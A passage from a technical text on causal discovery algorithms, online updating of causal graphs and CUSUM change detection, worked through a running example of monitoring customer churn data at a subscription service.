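FCI (Fast Causal Inference) starts from similar tests but allows for hidden confounders. In its graphs, a circle at the end of an edge means the data do not settle whether an arrowhead belongs there, and an arrowhead at both ends means the two variables share a hidden common cause. Glymour and colleagues describe a pattern that reveals such a cause. Suppose a household's money troubles, which the service does not record, cause both support contacts and late payments. Outages also cause contacts, and expired bank cards cause late payments. Outages are independent of late payments, and card expiries are independent of contacts. Contacts and late payments must therefore both be colliders, so the edge between them gets an arrowhead at each end. FCI suits a monitor whose designers doubt that they record every common cause, but it often leaves the direction of many edges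 undetermined.

Score-based search compares whole graphs. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the edge that most improves a score, typically the fit to the data minus a penalty for complexity. It then removes edges as long as doing so improves the score. With enough data, it finds the same equivalence class as PC under nearly the same assumptions. The score is also convenient for monitoring because it measures how well the old graph fits new data.

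NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the step-by-step search with continuous optimisation. It looks for a matrix W of edge weights that minimises the squared error of predicting each variable from its parents, plus a penalty on the weights. W must also satisfy tr(exp(W∘W)) = d, where d is the number of variables and W∘W squares each entry. This equation holds exactly when the graph has no cycles. But squared error depends on the units. In the churn example's original units, the true chain has a total error of 4, the lowest possible. If the service records prices in units ten times smaller, the true chain's error rises to 103, while a graph with the first arrow reversed has an error of only 83.25. Ignoring the penalty, NOTEARS would then return the wrong direction for that arrow. The method is easy to combine with other optimisation code, but a monitor should not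 rely on an arrow whose direction depends on the units.

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can determine directions that independence tests leave open. It assumes linear effects, no hidden confounders and non-normal noise. Regressing an effect on its cause leaves a residual that is independent of the cause, whereas regressing the cause on the effect leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with the effect but still depends on it, unless both variables are normal. LiNGAM fails on the churn data because all the noise there is normal. With uniform noise, it could recover the whole chain without background knowledge. It is therefore attractive when the noise is clearly skewed or heavy-tailed and the time order is unknown.

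PCMCI, which is designed for time series, first selects likely causes of each variable from past values. It then tests each candidate link while conditioning on the likely causes of both variables, so that a series' dependence on its own past does not produce false links. Petrungaro and Constantinou (2026), in *Time series causal discovery with variable lags*, explain that if all effects take at least one time step, time order fixes every direction and each equivalence class shrinks to one graph. This is a strong argument for using PCMCI in a monitor that reads sensors every second. With monthly churn data, usage may affect churn risk within the same month, and the variant PCMCI+ then has to orient that edge as PC does. The maximum delay also needs to be set generously. On daily COVID-19 data from the UK, Petrungaro and Constantinou's own method assigned 46.8% of its edges a delay of more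 than one day.

The computed part of the system requires no causal discovery. If a pipeline derives one quantity from another, the second is a cause of the first, and Leest and colleagues read these arrows from the dependency graphs that pipeline tools already produce. Arrows between quantities in the outside world still require experts, who may disagree. In the study by Jonnalagedda and colleagues, three annotators judged which company actions directly affect which items in financial statements. They were unanimous on 442 of 651 pairs, but on only 95 of the 222 pairs marked as direct in the final graph. A sensible approach is to take the pipeline's arrows from documentation, get forbidden and required edges from experts, and use an algorithm to learn the remaining edges. Online versions of these algorithms can update the graph later.

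### Hidden confounders and cancelling effects

In the earlier example, the rival's offers, which have a variance of 0.25, reduce usage and raise churn risk. Usage is a collider between price and the offers, so conditioning on it opens a path from price to churn risk. In a regression of churn risk on usage and price, the coefficient of price is −0.1, although price has no direct effect on churn risk. PC therefore keeps a false edge between price and churn risk. It also can no longer orient the edge between usage and churn risk, even given that price comes first. With about 1,100 customers, the test finds the false edge 80% of the time, and a larger sample makes this error more likely.

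A hidden confounder that affects both usage and churn risk can give a coefficient an implausible sign. In this example, higher prices seem to make customers with equal usage less likely to leave. It is more useful to be able to rule out such a confounder. If price causes usage, and price and churn risk are independent given usage, then there is no such confounder, assuming faithfulness.

An unstable training period can act like a confounder. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2020) shows that when a hidden factor changes two mechanisms over time, PC and FCI infer false edges from the pooled data. LiNGAM can fail even if only one mechanism changes. In the paper's example, the effect of one variable on another is 0.3 in one dataset and 0.7 in a second. After the datasets are merged, the residual depends on the cause even when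 the effect is regressed on the cause, which is the correct direction. One remedy is to add time as a variable, which also helps to locate a change.

When faithfulness is violated, PC removes true edges. If a direct effect of −0.4 cancels the effect of price through usage, as in the earlier example, PC finds price and churn risk independent, deletes the edge between them and again produces P → U ← Y, however large the sample. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellation has the same result in ordinary samples. With a direct effect of −0.3, detecting the remaining correlation 80% of the time requires about 1,300 customers.

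Some of these errors leave a contradiction between the tests and the graph. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a path through two intermediate variables cancels a direct effect. PC's output still connects the first and last variables, although they tested as independent. The churn example has only one intermediate variable, and its wrong graph agrees with every test that PC performed. Only outside knowledge, such as the fact that usage precedes churn risk, would expose the error.

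### Accuracy on realistic and real data

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems. Some were purely synthetic, some imitated operations such as healthcare delivery or lending, and some followed scientific formulas. The table gives mean F1 scores from 1,000 observations per system, without interventions. F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and a perfect score is 1. GIES is a version of GES that can also use interventions, and the baseline regresses variables on one another in random order.

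| Method | Synthetic | Operational | Scientific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order baseline | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

By this measure, LiNGAM and NOTEARS were hardly better than the baseline and sometimes worse, although the baseline made many more errors in total because it reports so many arrows. More data did not help much. In tests with 30 variables, scores improved mostly between 100 and 1,000 observations and levelled off after about 2,000.

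The leading method in the table is a neural network. *FoundCause* (2026) and *CDFM* (2026) each train a network on many synthetic systems so that it can produce a graph directly from a new dataset. The ranking changed on 13 real datasets with published graphs, where CDFM had the highest mean F1 at 0.39 and FoundCause fell to 0.21. The published graphs may contain errors, but a designer should still expect a learned graph to have many wrong or missing arrows.

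Jonnalagedda and colleagues obtained similarly discouraging results with data from 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. For each type of company action, they measured how often a method ranked a financial item that experts considered directly affected above one that they did not. A simple lagged correlation scored 82%, compared with 70% for the best discovery method, a form of LiNGAM, and 65% for PCMCI+. These figures overstate performance because some items are direct targets of many actions, and a score based on that fact alone reached 86% without any company data. After a correction for this, the correlation scored 64% and no discovery method exceeded 58%. The researchers had tuned most of the methods on the expert labels, so performance on new data would probably be lower.

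Part of the problem was that many actions were rare. The tests needed about 752 occurrences of an action to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations 80% of the time, and 40 of the 71 action types had fewer. Price changes and outages at a subscription service may be just as rare. The difficulty also went beyond the choice of conditioning variables. When the tests conditioned on the parents from the expert graph, they separated direct pairs from other pairs less well than before, possibly because the graph was incomplete or common causes were missing.

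### Monitoring with a partly wrong graph

How much an error in the graph matters depends on the monitor's task. The monitor does not need the arrows' directions to detect a change. All four graphs in the churn example's equivalence class factorise the same joint distribution, so any change in that distribution that preserves the independences must alter at least one factor in each graph. Testing the independences can detect changes that break them. Engineers need the directions when they want to know which mechanism changed. In the earlier example, reversing the first arrow made a wider spread of prices appear as a change in two factors.

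An extra arrow is fairly harmless if it comes from a variable that is not an effect of the target. If the graph wrongly includes P → Y, the monitor tracks churn risk given usage and price. That distribution still changes only if the mechanism of Y does, though the monitor loses some statistical power. A missing arrow is worse. Without P → U, the monitor tracks usage on its own, so the wider spread of prices sets off an alarm at usage even though the mechanism of U has not changed.

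Hidden confounders lead to alarms in the wrong place. As shown earlier, the observed link between usage and churn risk changes when the rival's offers become more variable. The monitor detects a real change but locates it in the mechanism of churn risk, when only the offers have changed. A monitor with a doubtful graph can therefore still be useful for detecting change, as long as engineers treat the location it gives as a lead to investigate.

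### Checks before deployment

Some checks need no graph. Jonnalagedda and colleagues recommend measuring extreme values, persistence over time, overlap between variables and how often each event occurs before running any discovery method. In their data, the most extreme 1% of rows accounted for between 27% and 76% of each item's sum of squares, so a few companies could dominate a regression. They also shifted the actions in time by at least five quarters, too far for the effects they were testing to appear, and reran each method. Anything a method still finds in the shifted data is an artefact. Engineers can also split the training period and compare the two halves. If a mechanism differs between them, the period is a poor reference.

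Edge frequencies show how much a graph depends on the particular sample. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the data with replacement, reruns the algorithm on each and counts how often each edge and direction appears. In a plant study that Glymour and colleagues describe, the researchers instead ran PC on 100 random half-samples and ranked genes by their estimated effect on flowering time. Four of the nine new candidates they could test in mutant plants affected it. For time series, resampling whole blocks of time is better because neighbouring observations are not independent. An edge that appears often is stable but may still be false. With 5,000 customers, the false edge between price and churn risk would appear in nearly every half-sample.

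Faltenbacher and colleagues propose a coherency score, which is the share of PC's tests that agree with its final graph. On a well-known dataset of car specifications, PC produced a graph without visible conflicts, but the score was 0.917, so at least one test result or assumption was wrong. Computing the score on increasingly large subsets helps distinguish these causes, because sampling errors become less common with more data, whereas violated assumptions can keep the score below 1.

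Held-out tests check the graph on records that were not used to learn it. The churn chain implies that, given usage, price is independent of churn risk and of contacts, and that usage is independent of contacts given churn risk. A failed test suggests a missing edge, a hidden confounder or a change since the training period. With very large samples, the size of the remaining dependence is more informative than its p-value.

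None of these tests can confirm a direction within an equivalence class. They would also fail to detect the hidden offers, because a graph with the false edge from price to churn risk is consistent with all the remaining independences. An experiment could reveal the error. If the service sent reminders to randomly chosen customers, and the reminders affected churn risk only through usage, the results would show that each extra unit of usage lowers churn risk by 0.8, whereas the learned graph predicts 1.0.

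## Updating the graph as data arrive

A reference graph that is accurate at deployment can be wrong a year later. Suppose the subscription service has recorded 1,000 customers when it replaces its support line with a chatbot, and customers at risk of leaving then contact support no more than others do. This change removes the edge from churn risk (Y) to support contacts (C). If the service reruns PC on the old and new records together at a 5% significance level, the old records will typically keep the edge in the graph until the service has recorded about 128,000 customers. A monitor therefore has to discount old data, and an online monitor has to do so without storing and reanalysing the whole history.

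### Tracking the covariance matrix

If all effects are linear and all noise is normal, PC needs only the means, the covariances and the sample size. *Tracking Time-varying Graphical Structure* (Kummerfeld and Danks, 2013) uses this fact in an algorithm called LoSST (Locally Stationary Structure Tracker), which updates these statistics with each observation and then discards the observation. For the four churn variables, it stores four means, ten variances and covariances, and a few running totals. LoSST assumes that the causal model stays constant for stretches of time, but that its coefficients, noise or edges may change without warning.

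Each observation has a weight w, and W is the sum of all weights so far. With primes for values after the update, the mean of variable i and its covariance with variable j become

μ′ᵢ = μᵢ + (w/W′)(xᵢ − μᵢ)
C′ᵢⱼ = [W Cᵢⱼ + W δᵢδⱼ + w(xᵢ − μ′ᵢ)(xⱼ − μ′ⱼ)] / W′,

where δᵢ = μ′ᵢ − μᵢ. If all weights are equal, the result is the ordinary covariance matrix of the full history. The effective sample size S replaces the actual count. A new observation always adds 1 to it, and if the new weight is k times the previous one, LoSST first divides the old S by k. S therefore equals the total weight divided by the newest weight.

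The weight of the next observation depends on how well recent observations fit the current estimates.

1. For each observation x, LoSST computes the squared Mahalanobis distance D = (x − μ)C⁻¹(x − μ)ᵀ, which measures how unusual x is given the estimated variances and correlations. When the estimates are exact, D in the churn example is P² + (U + 0.5P)² + (Y + 0.8U)² + (C − 0.7Y)², the sum of the four squared noise terms.
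2. It converts D into a p-value with Hotelling's T² distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of a covariance matrix estimated from S observations.
3. It pools the p-values so that a single outlier has little influence. Each p-value becomes a normal score z = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The pooled p-value is q = Φ(Σwz / √Σw²).
4. If q is at or above a threshold θ, the next observation gets the same weight as the last. If q is below θ, LoSST multiplies the weight by γ − (γ − 1)q/θ, which rises from 1 at q = θ to γ at q = 0.

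The newest observation is left out of the q that sets its weight, because including it would make the calculation circular. Kummerfeld and Danks chose θ = 0.05 and γ = 3 for the simulations after what they call "unsystematic investigation". Weights never fall, so they can become very large, but software can rescale them all by the same factor without affecting the results.

Running PC after every observation would take a lot of computation, so LoSST relearns the graph at random times. After each observation, the probability R of relearning increases to R + ν(1 − q)(1 − R), where ν sets the overall frequency. R returns to zero after each relearning. A poor fit makes q small, so R grows faster after a change. R also grows during stable periods, so LoSST may detect slow drift too.

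### Two updates by hand

Suppose 1,000 customers have each had a weight of 1, the estimates are exact and q is 0.5. On the standardised scales, the next customer has an average price (P = 0), a usage of −2, a churn risk of 2 and a support-contact value of −1. The squared distance is 0 + 4 + 0.16 + 5.76 = 9.92, more than half from the unexpectedly low number of support contacts. The p-value is about 0.04 and the normal score about −1.7. This observation looks suspicious on its own, but it lowers q only to 0.48.

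With a weight of 1, this customer lowers the covariance of churn risk and contacts from 1.260 to 1.257, and S becomes 1,001. If earlier customers had fitted poorly and q was already 0.025, the weight would be 3 − 2 × 0.025/0.05 = 2. The covariance would fall slightly further, to 1.254, but S would drop to 1,000/2 + 1 = 501.

If five customers in a row double the weight, the newest has a weight of 32 and S is 33, although the first 1,000 customers still hold 94% of the total weight. If the weight then stays at 32 for 250 more customers, the first 1,000 customers' share falls to 11%, compared with 80% without reweighting. By then the remaining correlation between churn risk and contacts is typically about 0.10, which is too weak for a test at the 5% level to detect with an effective sample of 283, so PC would usually drop the obsolete edge.

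The service has complete records only after the renewal season, when it learns the churn risk. Until then, it can run LoSST on price, usage and contacts. Contacts depend on usage through churn risk, so the graph of these three variables has an edge between usage and contacts, which disappears when Y → C does.

### How well it worked in simulations

Kummerfeld and Danks tested LoSST on random linear models with 4 to 20 variables. For each of eight combinations of size and density, they generated 500 datasets of 2,000 observations and replaced the whole model after the first 1,000. They compared LoSST with PC rerun on all the data so far, and both methods relearned the graph at the same fixed times. Before the change, the two methods were practically indistinguishable, so LoSST's ability to adapt did not worsen its performance in a stable period. After the change, PC added many false edges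 because it was analysing a mixture of two systems, while LoSST typically settled on a new graph within roughly 250 observations.

In another set of simulations, the coefficients and noise changed but the graph did not. LoSST again made fewer errors in adding and orienting edges. But for the first 200 observations after the change, it wrongly removed more edges than PC did. The churn example shows how this happens. At an effective sample size of 33, PC would lose the true edge between price and usage about half the time because the tests have too little power. PC on the full history tends to add false edges but keep the old ones, which helps when all the old edges are still correct. A monitor that treats every edge lost just after a reweighting as a structural change would therefore raise false alarms.

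The researchers tested random relearning by running LoSST 500 times on one stream of 10,000 observations whose model changed every 1,000. Relearning peaked after each change and occurred about once per 250 observations in stable periods. Errors were not significantly higher than when LoSST relearned after every observation. All these streams met LoSST's assumptions of linearity and normal noise, and none had hidden confounders.

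### Why no learner can both settle and stay alert

A learner is convergent if its output eventually settles on the true graph once that graph stops changing. It is diligent if it reacts to any change of a given size within a fixed number of observations, no matter how much data it has already processed. Kummerfeld and Danks cite a proof that no learner can be both convergent and diligent.

The conflict arises because improbable data can resemble a change. If a learner always reacts to a change within 50 customers, some runs of 50 customers must make it abandon its current graph. With normal noise, an unchanged system can produce much the same runs by chance, and in an endless stream it will do so repeatedly. A diligent learner reacts each time and so never settles, whereas a convergent one must learn to ignore such runs, including those that a real change produces. In practice, the conflict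 may be mild. If a misleading run has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each block of 50 customers, it occurs on average once in 50 million customers. The conflict is more serious for small changes, because noise produces similar data more often.

In LoSST, the settings γ and θ determine which property holds. With γ = 1, all weights stay equal and the algorithm is convergent. When both settings exceed 1, every observation outweighs the one before, because q can never exceed 1. This limits the effective sample size, which makes the algorithm diligent. For example, γ = 3 and θ = 1.001 give a limit of about 500. Weak edges then remain uncertain however long the stream stays stable. With an effective sample size of 500, a test at the 5% level misses a true correlation of 0.1 more than a third of the time.

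LoSST has neither property when θ is between 0 and 1, as in the simulations. It tends towards a stable graph but remains sensitive to outliers, and it responds more slowly as the history grows. When Y → C disappears, the average normal score falls from 0 to about −0.26. If q starts at 0.5 and the estimates stay fixed, q takes about 220 customers to fall to 0.05 after a history of 1,000, and about 620 after a history of 9,000. The actual delay would be somewhat longer, because the estimates gradually adjust to the new data. The error monitor DDM also responds more slowly as its history grows.

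An engineer can therefore calculate the sample size needed to detect the weakest edge that matters and avoid settings that keep S below it. If the resulting delay is too long, changing γ and θ will not help, and the engineer will need more informative variables or faster data. LoSST also applies the same weight to all variables, so it cannot retain data on a stable mechanism for longer than data on an unstable one. Kummerfeld and Danks suggest separate weights for each pair of variables, but they expect this to complicate the calculations and increase memory use.

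### DOCL and the versions for hidden confounders

LoSST grew out of DOCL (Dynamic Online Causal Learning), which the same researchers described in *Online Learning of Time-varying Causal Structures* (2012). DOCL tracks the same statistics and gave nearly the same results in simulations, including recovery in about 250 observations. It discounts old data more gently than LoSST does. With γ = 3, one DOCL step leaves old data with at least two-thirds of its weight, whereas a LoSST step can leave it with one-third. In DOCL's published formula, the probability of relearning grows faster when q is large. LoSST uses 1 − q instead, which makes more sense because a change lowers q.

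According to a footnote in the DOCL paper, the algorithm does not react when the only change is a fall in variance, and LoSST's formulas have the same limitation. New observations then lie unusually close to the mean, so their p-values are high. These high values also raise q, which can delay the response to a later change.

This blind spot affects the interpretation of the one real dataset in both papers, monthly changes in six US price indexes from 1967 to 2011. Both algorithms reacted to a run of moderately unusual months around 1980 but not to a single extreme month in 1995. The papers link the reaction to the Great Moderation, a long decline in economic volatility, but the algorithms more likely reacted to the turbulence that preceded it. Above-average distances triggered the reaction, and a decline in volatility should produce below-average ones.

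DOCL and LoSST inherit PC's assumption that there are no hidden confounders. *Online Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (Kocacoban and Cussens, 2019) replaces PC with FCI, which allows for hidden confounders. The resulting algorithm, OFCI (Online FCI), keeps DOCL's tracking and change detection, and still assumes linear effects and normal noise. Unlike DOCL, it gives the structure learner the actual sample size rather than the effective one. This makes the learner less likely to lose true edges after a change, but it also counts old, heavily discounted records as full evidence.

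A second version, FOFCI (Fast OFCI), also saves the conditioning sets that made pairs of variables independent in the previous graph. When it relearns the graph, it first checks whether those independences still hold and leaves out the edges between pairs that are still independent from the start. This sometimes halves the number of tests. If the whole graph has changed, FOFCI does the same work as OFCI.

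Each synthetic stream joined 10,000 observations from each of four random models, and every model had two hidden variables. After the first change of model, FCI run on the pooled data made many more errors than OFCI. For 40,000 observations of 8 variables, FCI took 7 seconds and OFCI took 9.5, but with 18 variables FCI took 2,475 seconds and OFCI took 202. In another comparison, on larger graphs that changed only slightly, FOFCI took 378 seconds for 200 variables and OFCI took 501.

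These tests do not show how quickly the algorithms would detect a change in a deployed system, because the researchers knew when the changes would happen and scheduled the relearning to match. On the larger graphs, the algorithms relearned only once every 10,000 observations, after each model had supplied all its data. Kocacoban and Cussens acknowledge that the algorithms sometimes need most of those data to learn a new model and would perform poorly if the structure changed rapidly.

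They also applied the detector to the price indexes, extended to 2018, and reported shifts around the recession of 1969–70, the stock market crash of 1987 and several later crises. These shifts overlap little with those reported in the original papers. Almost any list of alarms can look plausible when researchers match it to known events afterwards, so neither list is much evidence that the detector is accurate. A 2026 overview by Petrungaro and Constantinou still describes DOCL, LoSST, OFCI and FOFCI among the methods for changing structures.

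### Returning to a stored graph

LoSST permanently discards what it has learned about an old system, which is wasteful if that system returns. For example, a subscription service may alternate between a normal period and a holiday period with different usage habits. *Modeling Time-evolving Causality over Data Streams* (Chihara, Matsubara and colleagues, 2025) introduced ModePlait, which stores a separate model for each such regime.

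1. It checks how well the current regime's model reproduces the latest window, which had 50 time steps in the experiments.
2. If the error exceeds a threshold, it tries the other stored regimes.
3. If none fits, it creates a new regime from the window. Otherwise, it updates the selected regime with the newest value.

Each regime contains a matrix that separates the observed series into independent signals, and a description of how each signal grows, decays or oscillates. As in LiNGAM, reordering and rescaling the matrix gives the causal graph. This works only if effects are linear, noise is non-normal, and there are no cycles or hidden confounders. ModePlait could not orient the edges in the churn example because all the noise there is normal.

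The synthetic tests used five variables and regimes of 500 observations, arranged in sequences such as 1, 2, 1. Each missing, extra or reversed edge counted as one error. In four of the sequences, ModePlait averaged between 3.8 and 4.5 errors, and the best of seven other methods, NOTEARS, averaged between 5.0 and 5.7. The seven were at a disadvantage because they assume a single fixed graph. Accuracy was also low in absolute terms. An empty graph would make about five errors, because five variables form ten pairs and the edge density was 0.5.

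The evidence for forecasting is better. In a stream of COVID-19 infections from five countries, removing the causal part of ModePlait raised the error of its five-day forecasts from 0.588 to 0.758. The time per step does not depend on the length of the stream, but searching the stored regimes takes longer as their number grows. ModePlait ran up to 1,500 times faster than its competitors, some of which had to retrain from scratch. In monitoring, it can miss a change in the graph that barely affects its fit to the window, because it switches regimes only when that fit deteriorates.

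### Testing edges instead of whole regimes

Storing whole graphs becomes impractical when edges change independently. Ten edges that each switch on and off can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different graphs. Rabel and Runge (2026) avoid this in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* by changing the independence test so that it classifies each pair of variables as independent, dependent, or dependent only some of the time.

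The test divides the data into blocks of consecutive observations and computes a partial correlation in each. If the correlations are similar across blocks, an ordinary independence test follows. If they differ, the test checks whether the average of the weakest correlations is compatible with zero. PC, FCI or PCMCI can then use the results. The first run counts variables as dependent even if they are dependent only some of the time, which gives a graph of all edges that ever exist. Further runs produce one graph for each combination of edge states that occurs in the data. When Y → C disappears in the churn example, the correlations of contacts with price and usage vanish too, but the method can attribute all three changes to the loss of that single edge.

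This is a batch method, so it suits periodic reviews of stored data better than continuous updating. Its advantage over methods that first sort observations into regimes grows with the amount of data. Sorting always misplaces some observations, and these create a slight correlation between variables that are independent within a regime. With more samples, independence tests become sensitive enough to detect that correlation, which puts a false edge in the graph. In the simulations, clustering and Regime-PCMCI, which alternates between fitting graphs and reassigning observations, both became less accurate with more data.

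In preliminary tests on simple five-variable time series, the version with PCMCI+ identified changing edges with an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.58 for the best version of Regime-PCMCI. It took about 0.04 seconds of computing time per dataset, while the best Regime-PCMCI version took roughly 1,700 seconds, though on different hardware. With ten variables, 90% of the changing edges reported by the PCMCI+ version were correct, but it found only half of the edges that actually changed.

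The method detects only edges that appear or disappear. It would miss a halving of the effect of usage on churn risk, although that change raises the model's error. It also needs about 1,000 observations or more, and Rabel and Runge have not yet tested it on real data. They prove that some assumption about the pattern of regimes is unavoidable, such as that each regime lasts for a while. If the order of the observations carries no information, data from two alternating systems can look exactly like data from a single more complicated one.

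### Keeping the edges that stay the same

If only a few mechanisms change at a time, a learner should not have to relearn the others. *MARLIN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two reinforcement-learning agents, which propose graphs and adjust their proposals according to a score. One agent learns the edges that persist across states of the system and keeps what it has learned. The other learns the edges specific to the current state and starts over when the state changes. By default, their proposals are weighted equally in the final graph.

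MARLIN's agents propose each graph as a list of d(d + 1) numbers for d variables. The first d numbers rank the variables and the rest determine which edges to keep. Edges can only point from higher-ranked to lower-ranked variables, which prevents cycles without a separate check. The score rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity. MARLIN can handle nonlinear effects but assumes additive, independent noise, which rules out hidden confounders. It relies on a separate algorithm to detect when the state changes.

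The synthetic tests started with an incomplete graph and moved towards the complete one, sometimes with false edges along the way. With 20 variables and linear effects, MARLIN averaged 5.2 edge errors, compared with 14.5 for a single-agent version. With 100 variables, the averages were 105.5 and 180.6, and MARLIN took about fifty times as long per batch as with 20. On two nonlinear datasets with 20 variables, MARLIN was three to five times as fast as earlier reinforcement-learning methods and made 55% fewer errors than the best of them on the first dataset and 35% fewer on the second. A parallel version was faster still but made about twice as many errors as MARLIN on the first dataset and 1.4 times as many on the second.

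The comparison favours MARLIN because successive graphs shared many edges and the other methods had to start again with each batch. There is also some evidence from real systems, where the true graph is unknown. Li and colleagues used the learned graphs to rank possible causes of 18 faults in an online shop's software. The true cause ranked first in 11 cases with MARLIN's graphs and in 7 with those of the best alternative.

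A simpler way to preserve edges is to penalise differences between successive graphs. Binish, Ahadh and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Causal Regulatory Networks (ECR-Net)*, penalise the sum of squared differences between the edge weights of neighbouring regimes. Their method learns all the graphs together from known change points, so it is not online. The squared penalty is also poorly suited to sparse change. Changing one edge by 0.8 adds 0.64 to the penalty, whereas changing four edges by 0.2 each adds only 0.16. A penalty on absolute differences would add 0.8 in both cases.

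### Windows, forgetting weights and stored regimes

The simplest way to forget old data is to use a sliding window, which keeps only the latest n observations. It makes no assumption about how often changes occur, but it requires storing n observations, and its length has to suit the speed of change. For example, if the effect of usage on churn risk falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.4 over 10,000 customers, the window's estimate lags behind the true effect by half the window's length. A longer window reduces sampling error but increases this lag.

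| Window (customers) | Error from lag | Sampling error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| 5,000 | 0.100 | 0.013 | 0.101 |

A window of 1,000 is the best choice here, but only for this rate of drift. If the effect halved abruptly instead, the same window would mix old and new customers until 1,000 more had arrived. The choice of window can also create apparent changes, which matters for calibrating the alarm. In Rabel and Runge's simulations, sliding windows improved with more data, but more slowly than the direct test, and they levelled off at a lower accuracy even with decision thresholds chosen in hindsight, which isn't possible in real monitoring.

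Forgetting weights reduce an observation's influence gradually, whereas a window drops it abruptly, and they don't require storing old observations. Weights with a constant forgetting rate suit slow drift, but they adapt too slowly after an abrupt change and discard useful data in stable periods. LoSST's variable weights are designed to handle abrupt changes after long stable periods. For continuous change, a model can also treat edge weights as functions of time. *Coarse-to-Fine Learning of Dynamic Causal Structures* (2026) tests a method of this type on edge weights that follow sine and cosine curves. It reports that an earlier method, which describes the change with a differential equation, had difficulty when the edge weights changed drastically.

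Stored regimes help most when conditions recur. Suppose the monitor has stored both versions of the system, with and without the edge from churn risk to contacts. Each complete customer record adds an average of 0.44 to the log odds in favour of the true version. Starting from even odds, about 16 customers are enough to reach 1,000 to 1, whereas LoSST needs hundreds to relearn the graph. Stored regimes suit gradual change poorly, because the monitor must divide a continuous process at arbitrary points and may accumulate many nearly identical graphs.

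Storing regimes can also cause the monitor to miss a repeated fault. If the faulty database join from the earlier example recurs, the monitor may switch to the graph it learned during the last fault and report a good fit. The service should therefore record whether each stored regime was harmless, and raise an alarm whenever the monitor returns to one that was not.

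## Testing for a change while the data arrive

An updated graph differs slightly from the reference graph after almost every batch, because estimates fluctuate even in a stable system. The subscription service therefore needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to be chance. An ordinary test of one mechanism, repeated daily at the 5% level, raises a false alarm about once every 20 days and does not use the evidence from previous days. Sequential tests combine the evidence over time, with an alarm threshold based on how rare false alarms should be.

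### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM (cumulative sum), which Page published in 1954, compares two versions of a mechanism. One is the reference version p₀ and the other is the version p₁ that would hold after a particular change. For the mechanism of support contacts, each complete customer record gives a log-likelihood ratio

ℓ = ln [p₁(C | Y) / p₀(C | Y)],

which is positive if the record fits the changed mechanism better. CUSUM adds these values but never lets the sum fall below zero. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) gives the recursion as

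Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), with S₀ = 0,

and the alarm goes off when Sₙ passes a threshold h. Because of the floor at zero, a long stable history does not slow detection, as it does in DDM.

Suppose p₁ is the version in which the edge from churn risk to contacts has disappeared. Then ℓ = 0.245Y² − 0.7YC. A customer with a churn risk of 2 and an average number of contacts (C = 0) adds 0.98 to the sum. A customer with the same risk and C = 1.4, the value the reference mechanism predicts, subtracts 0.98. A customer with average churn risk (Y = 0) adds nothing, because both versions predict the same contacts.

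If only this mechanism changes, the other factors of the joint distribution cancel in the likelihood ratio, so testing this mechanism alone loses no evidence. The test is also insensitive to changes in the other factors. As long as the mechanism of contacts has not changed, exp(ℓ) averages 1 at every level of churn risk, so the false-alarm bound below still holds if a price rise puts more customers at risk of leaving.

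*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) states that a CUSUM threshold of h gives an average run length (the expected number of observations before a false alarm) of at least eʰ. A betting argument shows why. A bettor stakes one unit on the changed mechanism at each new observation, and every later observation multiplies all existing stakes by its likelihood ratio. While nothing has changed, each stake has an expected value of 1, so the expected total after n observations is n. CUSUM raises an alarm when the largest stake reaches eʰ, and the total is then at least eʰ. The average run length must therefore be at least eʰ too.

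After a real change, the mean of ℓ is D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new mechanism from the old. The sum therefore rises by D per observation on average, and takes about h/D observations to climb from zero to h. In work reviewed by *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Lorden measured the expected delay in the worst case, over all change points and all data that might precede them. By this measure, CUSUM is exactly optimal among detectors with the same average run length, according to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023). As the required run length γ grows, the delay approaches ln γ / D.

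### Delays in the running example

To allow one false alarm per 10,000 observations, the service can set h = ln 10,000, or about 9.21. With labels, the loss of the edge from Y to C has a divergence of 0.49 × 1.8/2 = 0.441. Without labels, the service can test only the distribution of contacts given usage, which changes from a normal with mean −0.56U and variance 1.49 to one with mean 0 and variance 1, a divergence of 0.167. If the effect of U on Y is halved instead, the divergence is 0.1 with labels and 0.033 without.

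| Change | Delay with labels | Delay from U and C alone |
|---|---|---|
| Edge from Y to C disappears | 21 customers + label delay | 55 customers |
| Effect of U on Y halves | 92 customers + label delay | 280 customers |

The test without labels needs more customers, but it often finishes sooner. It needs 34 more to detect the lost edge and 188 more to detect the halved effect, so it is faster when those extra customers arrive before the labels do. Since labels arrive only after the renewal season, the first alarm would usually come from U and C, though the service would still need labels to tell which mechanism had changed.

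How much labels add depends on the application. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studies how to detect when a language model's output starts to contain fabrications. Its 33 measured features supplied an estimated 3.5 units of log-likelihood evidence per token (a word or part of a word), and the labels would have supplied 4.6. In the churn example, labels roughly triple the evidence.

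All these delays are for a service that knows the distributions before and after the change. They are also somewhat too long, because the bound eʰ underestimates the average run length when each observation carries little evidence. According to random-walk theory, the average run length for small steps is approximately (eʰ − h − 1)/D. For the halved effect with labels, that is about 100,000 rather than 10,000. A threshold of about 6.9 would therefore be enough for an average run length of 10,000, and would reduce the delay from 92 customers to roughly 60.

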